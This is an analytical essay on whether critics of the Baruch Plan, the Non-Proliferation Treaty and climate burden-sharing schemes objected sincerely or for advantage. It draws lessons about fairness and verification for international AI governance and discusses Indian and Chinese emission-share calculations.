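Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the US government's plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international organisation would control the raw materials for bombs and do all dangerous nuclear work itself. Baruch took most of this from an earlier American report, which had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. He added penalties. According to OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, he wanted punishment to be "immediate and certain", with no country able to veto it in the Security Council.

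*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's foreign minister to his government, lists Baruch's steps in order. Countries would first agree on an adequate system of control, which included renouncing the bomb as a weapon, and put it into effective operation. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its technical knowledge only after that.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks first, and that controls could follow.

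Each country proposed a sequence of steps that put the risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, and the two could have argued for years over whether the controls were adequate yet. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Small alternating steps might have spread the risk. The commission's mandate, quoted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, was to work in stages, each building confidence for the next.

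The Soviet complaint about the order of steps in Baruch's plan was therefore accurate. A critic quoted in a record at the National Library of New Zealand said that the plan "postponed everything essential", because the United States would give up the bomb only after a series of difficult and slow conditions had been met. The accuracy of the complaint does not show that it was the reason the Soviet Union refused the plan.

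The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes messages from Stalin's personal files. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Later that month Molotov told the UN that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. In November he told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding a point in favour of it, and Stalin agreed.

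The Soviet leaders took care over how their proposals looked, but this doesn't mean they wanted them adopted. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

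Gromyko also said that Stalin understood that President Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin believed what his diplomats said about American motives, and would have built the bomb even if he had not. The United States never offered to disarm first, so nobody can be sure what he would have done if it had.

### The bargain of 1968

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, followed by Britain, France and China. President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By 1967 the superpowers had a common interest in stopping others from getting the bomb, and on 24 August they put forward a draft treaty at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970.

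The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides countries into nuclear-weapon states and all others. The articles that matter most in the dispute set different obligations for the two groups.

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not give anyone nuclear weapons, or help states without them to get them | – |
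| II | – | Must not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Need not accept inspections | Must accept international inspections of all their nuclear material |
| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and should help others develop it where they can | Have the same right, and a claim to that help |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Have the same duty |

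Non-nuclear countries accepted precise obligations under Articles II and III, which inspectors can check, in exchange for a promise of disarmament negotiations under Article VI. Article VI has no deadline and sets no limit on anyone's arsenal. It requires governments to negotiate but not to reach a result, so a nuclear power can say for decades that it is complying.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Choosing a date that had already passed made sense, since a future one would have encouraged countries to test before the deadline. But the definition doesn't depend on how a country behaves. China qualified because it had first tested a little over two years before the cutoff. India, which first tested in 1974, can join only if it gives up its weapons.

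The rule is also very hard to change. Article VIII requires any amendment to be approved by a majority of members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which members were to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons lost their main opportunity to demand more.

### What the critics said

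According to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a legal reprint of the text, the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia as voting against. It lists India, Brazil, Argentina and thirteen African countries as abstaining, along with France, which the treaty would recognise as a nuclear-weapon state.

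India had set out its conditions before the draft treaty appeared. In March 1967 its government told parliament that the treaty should not be "discriminatory" or unequal, and should not hold back peaceful nuclear science in developing countries (Parliament of India, 1967). But the government also welcomed the growing agreement between the Americans and the Soviets.

V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate in Geneva, objected to how others described India's demands. He told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the matter had "nothing to do with compensation" and that nobody wanted a quid pro quo. He thought a country that builds more warheads is also spreading nuclear weapons, so a treaty against proliferation should restrain the countries that already have them. Trivedi thought it was wrong to see such a treaty as a bargain in which some states give up the bomb and others promise to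 disarm, which is how defenders of the NPT usually describe it. In his view, this treated disarmament as something given in exchange rather than as part of the same task.

João Augusto de Araújo Castro was Brazil's foreign minister until 1964. *Um mundo que também é nosso*, a book from FUNAG, the Brazilian foreign ministry's publishing arm, credits him with the idea of the "freezing of world power". He argued that the treaty treated strong countries as adult and responsible and weak ones as immature, although there was little historical reason to think that power makes a country careful. He saw the permanent seats on the UN Security Council the same way. He thought the leading states were trying to preserve the mid-twentieth-century distribution of power forever.

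This criticism is close to the ladder-kicking charge, but it predicted poorly. Japan and West Germany became rich and influential without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union collapsed even though it had tens of thousands of them. The treaty preserved the divide between countries with nuclear weapons and those without, but countries could still gain or lose other kinds of power.

The best-known version of the complaint came after India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He asked why Indian bombs should be dangerous if the bombs of the five recognised powers made the world safer. He wrote that either all countries should disarm or all should have equal security. He noted that India had called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954, before it had anything to test, and had proposed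 a step-by-step plan for abolishing nuclear weapons in 1988. He said that the extension of the NPT in 1995 had made the five arsenals legitimate for ever. In 1996, after more than 2,000 tests, governments had agreed on a test ban that put pressure on India to join.

He used the word "apartheid" for a system in which some countries have the bomb, many others have the protection of an ally with the bomb, and only Africa and southern Asia have neither. Indian officials had been making this complaint since the late 1960s, according to Nautilus Institute's *Think Again*.

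Singh's essay also argues from India's security. China had attacked India in 1962, had tested a bomb in 1964 and was, he said, helping Pakistan to build one. India would have had these reasons for wanting a bomb even if the NPT had been fair. The treaty's unfairness explains why India felt free to refuse it, but the danger from its neighbours does more to explain why India wanted the weapons.

A writer in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved. The writer noted that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent", and treated the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid as an excuse by the bomb's apologists. Whatever the motive, India's nuclear tests did not make the region more equal in the way Singh had hoped, and Pakistan carried out its own two weeks later.

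An answer to Singh's question about Indian bombs is that every additional nuclear state is another one that might have an accident or misread an attack. The five powers can't comfortably give this answer, because it is equally a reason against their own arsenals.

### What the treaty gave countries without bombs

Countries with no nuclear weapons also have reason to fear each other. If two rivals suspect each other of working on a bomb, each may start a programme it would rather not pay for. Under the NPT, both promise not to build one and accept inspections. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the United States or Russia ever disarms. *A Broken Bargain*, from the British think tank BASIC, describes a "collective-security logic" among the non-nuclear states, although it adds that this also rests on an assurance that the nuclear powers are pursuing disarmament.

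The treaty has a good record of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them today: the five that the treaty recognises and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The American organisation NTI credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), which is otherwise harsh about the treaty's condition, also calls this record impressive.

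The treaty is not the only reason fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy forecast. Bombs are expensive and difficult to make, and many countries that could have built them, such as Japan and West Germany, had an American promise of protection. But the gap between his forecast and the outcome is hard to reconcile with the view that the NPT only protected the privileges of five states.

How much a country gained from this protection depended on its neighbors. Brazil's main rival was Argentina, which had no bomb, so inspections in both countries could reassure both. India's rivals were China, which the treaty allowed to keep its weapons, and Pakistan, which never joined. Signing would have restrained India but neither of its rivals. Indian officials therefore had a better case than most other critics when they said that the treaty did little for their country's security.

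### What the critics did later

A government that objects to a rule on principle should still object when the rule starts to work in its favour. This is a rough test of sincerity, because governments and their circumstances change, but it gives some evidence that can't be found in speeches.

| Critic | Complaint | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The Baruch Plan would preserve a monopoly (1946) | Tested a bomb in 1949 and helped draft the NPT in 1967 |
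| China | The 1963 test ban was a fraud | Tested a bomb in 1964 and joined the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state in 1992 |
| India | The NPT is unequal | Tested in 1974 and 1998, and accepted an exemption from export rules in 2008 |
| Brazil | The NPT freezes world power | Joined as a non-nuclear state in 1998 and went on complaining |

The Soviet Union changed sides most completely. In the 1950s it supported India and other developing countries in opposing international safeguards on nuclear technology. By 1967 it was co-author of a treaty that imposed such safeguards on them. It had become one of the countries that its old argument about monopolies was aimed at, though it had found no flaw in that argument.

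#### China

China first criticized the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It called the treaty a fraud meant to protect the three powers' monopoly. China had good reason to see the treaty as a threat, since it was a year away from its own first test, in October 1964, and a new nuclear power needed tests much more than the old ones did. It also refused for more than twenty years to join the NPT, which it called discriminatory, before joining in 1992.

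Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, asked in a 1996 article in *The China Journal* whether changes like this were learning or adaptation. A government learns when it changes its mind about what makes it secure, and adapts when it keeps its old beliefs but changes its behaviour to suit new circumstances. He concluded that China had mostly adapted, although he thought its growing community of arms control specialists could lead to some learning in time.

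The terms of the NPT fit his conclusion. China could keep its weapons, did not have to accept inspections and had no deadline for disarming. It did promise not to help other countries get the bomb, and to sell them nuclear materials only under inspection. Singh complained that it went on helping Pakistan with missiles even after giving assurances.

But self-interest does not fully explain why China stayed out of the treaty for so long. China would have qualified as a nuclear-weapon state from the beginning, on the same terms as the others, and could have taken that status in the 1970s if it had cared only about advantage. The delay suggests that the objection meant something to Chinese leaders at the time, or that they cared about how they looked to the developing countries they claimed to speak for. France also qualified from the start and waited until 1992, so ideology cannot be the only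 explanation either.

#### India

India had less to gain by joining the treaty, because it would have had to disarm, and it later got much of what it wanted without joining. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, had formed in response to India's first nuclear test. Its rules required a country outside the five recognized nuclear states to accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities before it could buy reactors or fuel. In September 2008, after American lobbying, the group waived this rule for India. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and continue its halt on nuclear testing, but it kept its weapons and the military facilities that supply them.

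The waiver left the division between nuclear haves and have-nots in place and moved India closer to the haves. Pakistan wanted a similar arrangement and did not get one. India later applied to join the suppliers' group, which would have given it a say over what others could buy. China, which had once refused the NPT as discriminatory, opposed India's application on the ground that India had not signed the treaty.

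India may still have meant its complaint. A person can think a tax is unjust and still accept an exemption, and India would have helped nobody by refusing to buy fuel for its power stations. Singh had also openly offered two alternatives, disarmament for everyone or equal security for India, and the waiver gave India part of the second. But India's acceptance of the waiver does suggest that Indian governments were troubled most by their own place in the system, and that they could live with the inequality once it hurt them less.

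#### Brazil

Brazil's record is the hardest to explain if the complaint was only a cover for wanting a bomb. Under military rule, the country ran a secret nuclear programme alongside its civilian one. Civilians took over in 1985, and in 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995. Brazil's congress approved the treaty in July 1998 and the president put it into effect that December, according to a report by the Government of Brazil (2015).

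The five powers still had not disarmed, and the treaty was no fairer than in 1968. Brazil joined because its rivalry with Argentina had cooled and because staying out had made it harder for the government to get the foreign investment and technology it wanted. *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts* (Duarte, 2017) traces the change in Brazilian attitudes through this treaty and an earlier one that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America.

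Brazil kept objecting after it joined the treaty. Five years after the 2000 review conference, the Brazilian government published a statement expressing concern at the nuclear powers' slow progress on disarmament and arguing that "What does not exist cannot proliferate". In its 2015 report, Brazil called non-proliferation merely a means to the treaty's real purpose, a world without nuclear weapons. *O resgate da discussão sobre o “congelamento do poder mundial”* (Souza, 2014) describes how Araújo Castro's idea of a "freezing of world power" returned to discussion under presidents Lula and Dilma Rousseff, when Brazil was trying to raise its standing in the world.

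By this time Brazil no longer needed the argument to keep open the option of building a bomb, which makes it easier to believe that its diplomats meant it. The argument was still useful in other ways. Brazil has declined to accept the stricter inspections that most members now allow, partly on the ground that countries without weapons already carry most of the burden, and it has long wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council. But on the most important question, whether to give up the bomb for good, Brazil signed the treaty despite its sincere complaint.

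These histories suggest that sincerity matters less than it first seems. The Soviet Union probably believed its complaint and would have built the bomb in any case, while Brazil, which also believed its complaint, gave up the bomb. Looking at each country's rivals would have been a better way to predict what it would do than judging whether its diplomats were honest.

### Does slow disarmament weaken the treaty?

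If critics of the NPT were right that the nuclear powers would not keep their side of the bargain, the remaining question is whether this has made other states less willing to keep theirs. American officials have disagreed about this for years. President Obama said that progress on disarmament would put the United States in a stronger position against states that broke the rules.

Christopher Ford, who handled non-proliferation for the State Department under George W. Bush, was sceptical of the idea that disarming would win the United States more help against proliferators, which he called the "credibility thesis". He pointed out that the country had cut its arsenal enormously since the Cold War without getting noticeably more help. He concluded that governments often use slow disarmament as a pretext when they do not want to confront a neighbour or lose a customer.

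Jeffrey Knopf, a scholar of arms control, examined the argument in the journal *International Security* in 2012. He separated the ways disarmament might influence other governments, such as by satisfying their sense of fairness or making nuclear weapons look less valuable. He thought there was probably a modest link, stronger for some countries than others. Security and alliances usually matter more. On this view, a country would rarely build a bomb because the United States had been slow to disarm, but it might be less willing to accept tougher inspections or support sanctions on another country.

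Ford and Knopf disagree less than they appear to. Most governments that voice a grievance can mean it while a few use it as a pretext, and those few may cause the most trouble.

### The review conference of 2026

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the latest conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The treaty remains in force, with 191 members.

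None of the three failures was directly about slow disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) says that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes.

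Iran's behaviour at the conference is a good example of what Ford had in mind. Its delegate accused the United States, Britain and France of a "manifest violation" of their duty to disarm. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had at the time enriched uranium almost to weapons grade and was refusing inspectors access to sites that the United States had bombed the previous June. Iran says its programme is civilian. Two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had also attacked its nuclear facilities, which gave it a more specific grievance than most countries had, and one unrelated to the pace of disarmament.

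The conference gave the old critics some of their best evidence on disarmament. Chatham House reports that the five recognised powers forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, and even milder requests that they be more open about their arsenals. The UN's account lists other language that disappeared between the first draft and the fourth, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean that the five may keep their weapons indefinitely. Jaswant Singh had argued in 1998 that the extension did mean they could keep them.

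The United States, Russia, Britain and France cut their arsenals a great deal after the Cold War. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. In January 2025 it had 12,241, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. France has announced an expansion. China, which used to denounce other countries' monopoly, never cut its arsenal and is now expanding it faster than before.

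The critics were right that Article VI would not make the five disarm, but partly wrong about what would follow. *Think Again* predicted that few countries would keep supporting a system that perpetuates this inequality, but no country has left the treaty since North Korea did in 2003 (Uppsala University, 2026). After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, said the nuclear powers were simply wrong to assume that others would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep their own. Yet the nuclear powers have not kept theirs for more than half a century, and there has been no formal mass withdrawal from the treaty.

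Membership may be a poor measure, though, because countries can stay in a treaty but stop putting effort into it. Uppsala University warns that this one could fade into irrelevance. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found in November that members were still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful nuclear energy. If Knopf is right, the harm from slow disarmament should show up in how much effort members put in. That harm builds up slowly and is hard to attribute to any one cause.

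### How far the comparison reaches AI

Atomic bombs had already destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki when Baruch made his offer, and none of the critics doubted that nuclear weapons could kill on an enormous scale. Gromyko proposed to ban them, India asked for an end to tests, and Brazil still describes their abolition as the treaty's highest aim. The critics objected to the terms they were offered and distrusted the motives of those offering them. Singh came closest to doubting the risk when he suggested that the bombs would be no more dangerous in Indian hands than in American ones.

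No AI system has yet caused such a catastrophe, so a government can also reject the warnings because it thinks they are false. The nuclear record is little help in persuading such a government, but it suggests that the quarrel would continue even after the government was persuaded. The negotiators in Geneva in 1967 all agreed about the danger, and almost sixty years later their successors are still arguing about who should give up what.

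*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. It lists several differences that critics of the comparison raise. A nuclear weapon is a specific object with a single purpose, whereas AI is useful throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because people can learn from understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

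The first of these differences makes the critics' case stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. The NPT could forbid weapons while promising everybody nuclear power stations. Civilian and military uses were never fully separate, as the dispute over Iranian uranium shows, but a country like Brazil could give up the bomb without giving up nuclear energy. Denying a country only the dangerous uses of a frontier AI model is much harder. Going without nuclear weapons did not prevent a country from growing as fast as its neighbours, but going without the best AI might. Araújo Castro's prediction about frozen power, which failed for the bomb, could therefore come closer to the truth for AI.

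The NPT's dividing line would also be hard to copy for AI. A nuclear explosion is a public event with a date, so everyone could agree on who had crossed the line before 1967, but AI capability grows gradually. Governments could draw a line at a certain amount of computing power, but Gupta and Reddie's objection to such thresholds would apply, and the line would have to move as developers learned to do more with less computing power. However, governments would have to renegotiate the line each time it moved, and followers would have more chances to ask for better terms than the NPT has given India.

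Inspection would also be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Uranium is a physical material, and making it into a bomb takes large and distinctive factories. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, which is why several of the proposals Hatz reviews would control them. But a finished model is a file, and inspectors have no way to count the copies people make of it.

Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that concludes the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb suggests that this was not his only reason, but the study is still right to advise that a country that leads in AI should not expect rivals to find a plan fair if it locks in that country's advantage. According to the study, the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers could each destroy the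 other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

The United States and China are not in that position with AI. The American lead is small, but the United States still wants to enlarge it and China hopes to close it. If they ever decided that they had more to fear from the spread of dangerous AI than from each other, they might write the rules together, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1967. That would give China a reason to drop its complaint about exclusive clubs and India a reason to revive it.

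## Did poor countries doubt climate change or the terms of the remedy?

When governments began negotiating about climate change, countries that had grown rich on coal and oil were warning that disaster could follow if others did the same. The worst effects were still forecasts, so a suspicious government could reject the warning as well as the terms of the remedy. In that respect, the climate dispute is closer to the AI dispute than the nuclear dispute was.

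One of the first detailed replies accepted that the danger was real. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, wrote that warming could submerge the Maldives and much of the coast of India and Bangladesh, and criticised the American president, George H. W. Bush, for treating it as a myth. But they called the idea that India and China shared the blame "environmental colonialism".

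### An Indian recount

They criticized a ranking by the World Resources Institute (WRI), a Washington research group that had worked with two UN agencies. The ranking put Brazil third, China fourth and India fifth among the countries responsible for the build-up of greenhouse gases.

Oceans, plants and chemical reactions in the air remove much of what people emit. By WRI's figures, the world released 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and nature removed 17,500 million, which left 13,600 million to build up in the atmosphere. WRI divided the blame for this build-up among countries in proportion to their emissions. India produced 12 per cent of the world's methane, for example, so WRI held it responsible for 12 per cent of the methane that stayed in the air.

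Agarwal and Narain kept WRI's emission figures but gave every person in the world an equal share of the emissions that nature removed. They blamed a country only for what it emitted above its people's combined share. Countries that exceeded their shares could offset the excess with whatever other countries left unused.

Suppose a rich country has 100 million people, a poor one has 1,000 million, and each emits 1,000 million tonnes a year. If nature removes 1,100 million tonnes, 900 million remain in the air. WRI's method attributes 450 million to each country. The Indian method allows each person one tonne, so the poor country has used exactly its share and the rich one is responsible for all 900 million.

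With real figures the results were nearly as stark.

| | Share of the blame, WRI (%) | Share of the blame, Agarwal and Narain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.95 | 27.44 |
| Soviet Union | 11.70 | 13.08 |
| Brazil | 10.34 | 18.21 |
| China | 6.44 | 0.57 |
| India | 3.90 | 0.013 |
| All developing countries | 47.40 | 33.05 |

Brazil's share went up because WRI had used an estimate that 8 million hectares of the Brazilian Amazon were lost in 1987, an exceptional year in which landowners hurried to clear forest before a tax credit ended. Agarwal and Narain used a ten-year average instead, and this better data changed Brazil's share more than a fairer formula did. Brazil's share fell to about 4 per cent and that of all developing countries to 21 per cent.

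Equal shares are a moral choice, though Agarwal and Narain presented them as the obvious rule. WRI also made a moral choice when it gave the biggest polluters the most credit for the emissions that nature absorbs. The Indian method also has a physical weakness. Oceans absorb so much carbon dioxide partly because people have already added so much to the air, so the amount nature removes in a year is not a permanently safe allowance.

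They also objected to ignoring what the emissions were for. They asked whether anyone could equate the exhaust of large cars in Europe and North America with methane from the rice fields and working cattle of subsistence farmers in West Bengal or Thailand. They called the farmers' emissions "survival emissions" and those from the cars "luxury emissions". The distinction is persuasive, but they did not use it in their own calculation, where a tonne from a rice field counts the same as any other. Using national totals also hides the luxury emissions of rich Indians, because they are added to the small emissions of poor ones.

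Agarwal and Narain wanted countries to trade their unused shares, which would have brought India 8.3 billion dollars a year, about half of what it was investing annually in electricity. The United States would have paid 44.6 billion, mostly in fines to a global climate fund. India's potential gain is a reason to check their arithmetic, but it does not make equal shares unfair.

Not all sympathisers liked the term "environmental colonialism". In Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, a reply by the Chinese geographer Zhao Songqiao appeared under a heading that called it too strong. Agarwal never treated global warming as an invention, and in a later paper, *Adressing the challenge of climate change*, he called it possibly the biggest environmental challenge facing humanity.

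### Equal cuts and equal shares

The same two imaginary countries show why a limit that sounds equal may not be. Suppose they agree to halve their combined emissions of 2,000 million tonnes.

| Tonnes per person | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 1 |
| If each halves its emissions | 5 | 0.5 |
| If everyone gets an equal share of the same total | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cut needed to reach an equal share | 91% | 9% |

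Equal percentage cuts and equal shares per person reduce total emissions by the same amount. Equal percentage cuts still let each person in the rich country emit ten times as much as each person in the poor one, while equal shares require the rich country to make almost all of the reduction.

Equal shares have problems too. A 91 per cent cut could wreck the rich country's economy if it had to come quickly, though buying unused shares from another country would reduce the harm. People in cold places need more heating. A country's allowance would also grow with its population, which rewards governments for something unrelated to emissions. Few negotiators have insisted on equal shares immediately, but the second row of the table makes it hard to call the halving fair.

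### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Under the 1992 UN climate convention, governments were to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. Every member had duties, but each country's duties depended on what it had contributed to the problem and what it could afford. An annex listed the industrialised countries.

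Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding limits that were to bring their emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level on average between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no limits but kept general duties, such as reporting their emissions. They could also host projects that earned credits for industrialised countries.

The US Senate had rejected this arrangement in advance, voting 95 to 0 in July 1997 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that set limits for industrialised countries unless developing ones accepted commitments in the same period. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it. In 2001 President George W. Bush said he opposed it because it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy.

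The objection had substance. Chinese emissions grew by 5.9 per cent a year between 1996 and 2005, according to the Chinese researchers discussed below, a rate that doubles emissions in twelve years. The world's emissions could have risen even if rich countries had met every Kyoto target. But in 2005 the average American emitted more than four times as much as the average Chinese person, and American emissions were rising too.

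Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the list classified countries by their position in a single year and was hard to revise. This time the defect favoured the countries that had been behind. Qatar and Singapore still counted as developing countries under the convention after they had become richer than much of Europe. In 2015 the Paris Agreement largely replaced the division with national pledges, which every member makes and updates.

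Developing countries could defend their position without disputing the science. South Centre's *The Equitable Sharing of Atmospheric and Development Space* (2013), from a think tank of developing countries, begins with the need to prevent "disastrous consequences" and presents it alongside the need to end poverty and divide the effort fairly.

### Ding Zhongli's trap

In China, the argument about shares reached further into the past and came with some doubt about the science. Ding Zhongli is a geologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, he and his colleagues calculated how much each country had a right to emit (Ding, Duan and colleagues, 2009, *Control of Atmospheric CO2 Concentration by 2050*).

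They began with a ceiling of 470 parts of carbon dioxide per million parts of air in 2050, compared with 379.75 in 2005. Each extra part per million means 2.12 billion more tonnes of carbon in the air. They assumed that nature would go on absorbing 54 per cent of emissions, and that changes in land use, such as clearing forests, would add 1.5 billion tonnes a year for 45 years. That left this much for fossil fuels, in billions of tonnes of carbon:

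$$\frac{(470-379.75)\times 2.12}{1-0.54}-45\times 1.5\approx 348$$

Each country's allowance ran from 1900 to 2050. For each past year, it was the country's population multiplied by the world's average emissions per person. For the future, it was an equal share per person of the 348 billion tonnes the world had left to emit. The United States had used up its allowance of 31.6 billion tonnes by 1963. China had emitted 25.7 billion of its 135.6 billion tonnes, so it could claim almost a third of what the world had left.

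Ding and colleagues then examined a proposal by the G8, a group of leading industrial countries, for the world to halve its emissions by 2050 while the G8 cut theirs by 80 per cent. They calculated that even with that cut, each person in the G8 would emit four times as much between 1990 and 2050 as each person elsewhere. They wrote that such an agreement would be among history's rare unequal treaties. In China, the phrase "unequal treaties" recalls the terms foreign powers imposed on the country in the nineteenth century.

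The comparison depends on adding up sixty years of emissions. On the same figures, and if populations stayed the same, the proposal would have narrowed the gap between the two groups' annual emissions per person greatly but very slowly, from about 4.5 times in 2005 to 1.6 times in 2050.

That December the team published a second paper, *On the Major Proposals for Carbon Emission Reduction* (Ding, Duan and colleagues, 2009), which compared seven international plans and described a "trap" in the language of emission cuts. It had six steps:

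1. Argue that the world's temperature is highly sensitive to carbon dioxide.
2. Stress the disasters that warming could cause.
3. Decide that warming must stay below 2°C.
4. Work out the concentration that this allows, 450 parts per million.
5. Have rich countries go first, with definite percentage cuts.
6. Set the task of the developing countries.

The total is fixed by the fourth step, so whatever rich countries keep at the fifth is unavailable to everyone else. Some negotiators from developing countries were demanding that rich ones cut emissions by 40 per cent rather than 25 per cent by 2020. Ding's team calculated that even this would raise the allowance per person in developing countries only from 23.2 to 26.2 tonnes of carbon over 45 years, compared with 61.2 in rich ones. China would have used up its allowance by 2021 instead of 2019.

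The Centre for Science and Environment, Agarwal and Narain's organisation in India, also complained in *Burden Sharing* that negotiators were first deciding what industrialised countries could do, and so deciding "what the rest of the world will be compelled to do".

This part of the argument is sound, because if the total is fixed, the followers get only what the leaders leave, even if everyone is honest. But the word "trap" suggests that someone set it on purpose. Ding's evidence is that the plans tended to favor the countries they came from. A plan by mainly American researchers allowed each American three times the emissions of each Chinese person up to 2030, and an Australian plan was relatively lenient toward Australia.

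His own plan suits China. It divides future emissions among countries by their populations in 2005, when China had 20 per cent of the world's people. The UN forecasts he used put China's share at 15 per cent by 2050. Nigeria and India, whose populations were growing faster, would get less per person than China. He was fairer about the past, conceding that rich countries had produced some of their emissions while inventing technology that others now use, so there was a case for starting the count later than 1900.

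#### Doubting the danger or the number

Ding accepted that only a minority of scholars denied the greenhouse effect, and he wanted a global limit on carbon dioxide. His doubts were about how much warming to expect. He wrote that climate models predicted anything from 1 to 6°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and that science could not tie the 2°C limit to one exact concentration. He warned against frightening the public unnecessarily. He suggested that under his plan the world might warm by less than 0.1°C a decade; it has since warmed at least twice as fast.

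China had something to gain from this doubt. In the second paper, China could emit about 90 billion tonnes of carbon up to 2050 under a ceiling of 450 parts per million, and about 110 billion under a ceiling of 470. The team expected China to emit between 110 and 130 billion. At the stricter ceiling, China would have had to buy allowances or slow its growth. The scientific uncertainty was real, so this does not prove that Ding chose his science to suit China's interests.

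His argument about shares does not depend on his doubts about the danger. If the danger is greater than he thought, countries can emit less in total, and a fair division matters more. A reader who rejects his forecast can still accept his complaint, but would also have to accept that a stricter limit might be needed, even on terms that China disliked.

### The low carbon plot

Some popular Chinese writers did reject the science. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chop and change*, Gou Hongyang, author of the 2010 book *Low-Carbon Plot*, claimed that Western governments and companies had invented man-made climate change to protect their way of life at the expense of the developing world.

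Gou inferred what is true from who benefits, which is the weak step in the ladder-kicking charge. Ding's argument about a trap also involves powerful countries and talk of disaster, but its conclusion is about how to divide emissions.

The sociologist John Chung-En Liu studied books of this kind published from 2008 to 2011. According to the fact-checking project Annie Lab (2023), his 2015 paper on "climate change skepticism with Chinese characteristics" treated the books as examples of a distinctive nationalism. The books are poor evidence of what most people thought. In a talk for the Harvard China Project that also drew on surveys and social media, Liu reported that the Chinese public had little doubt about the science but weak awareness of the subject.

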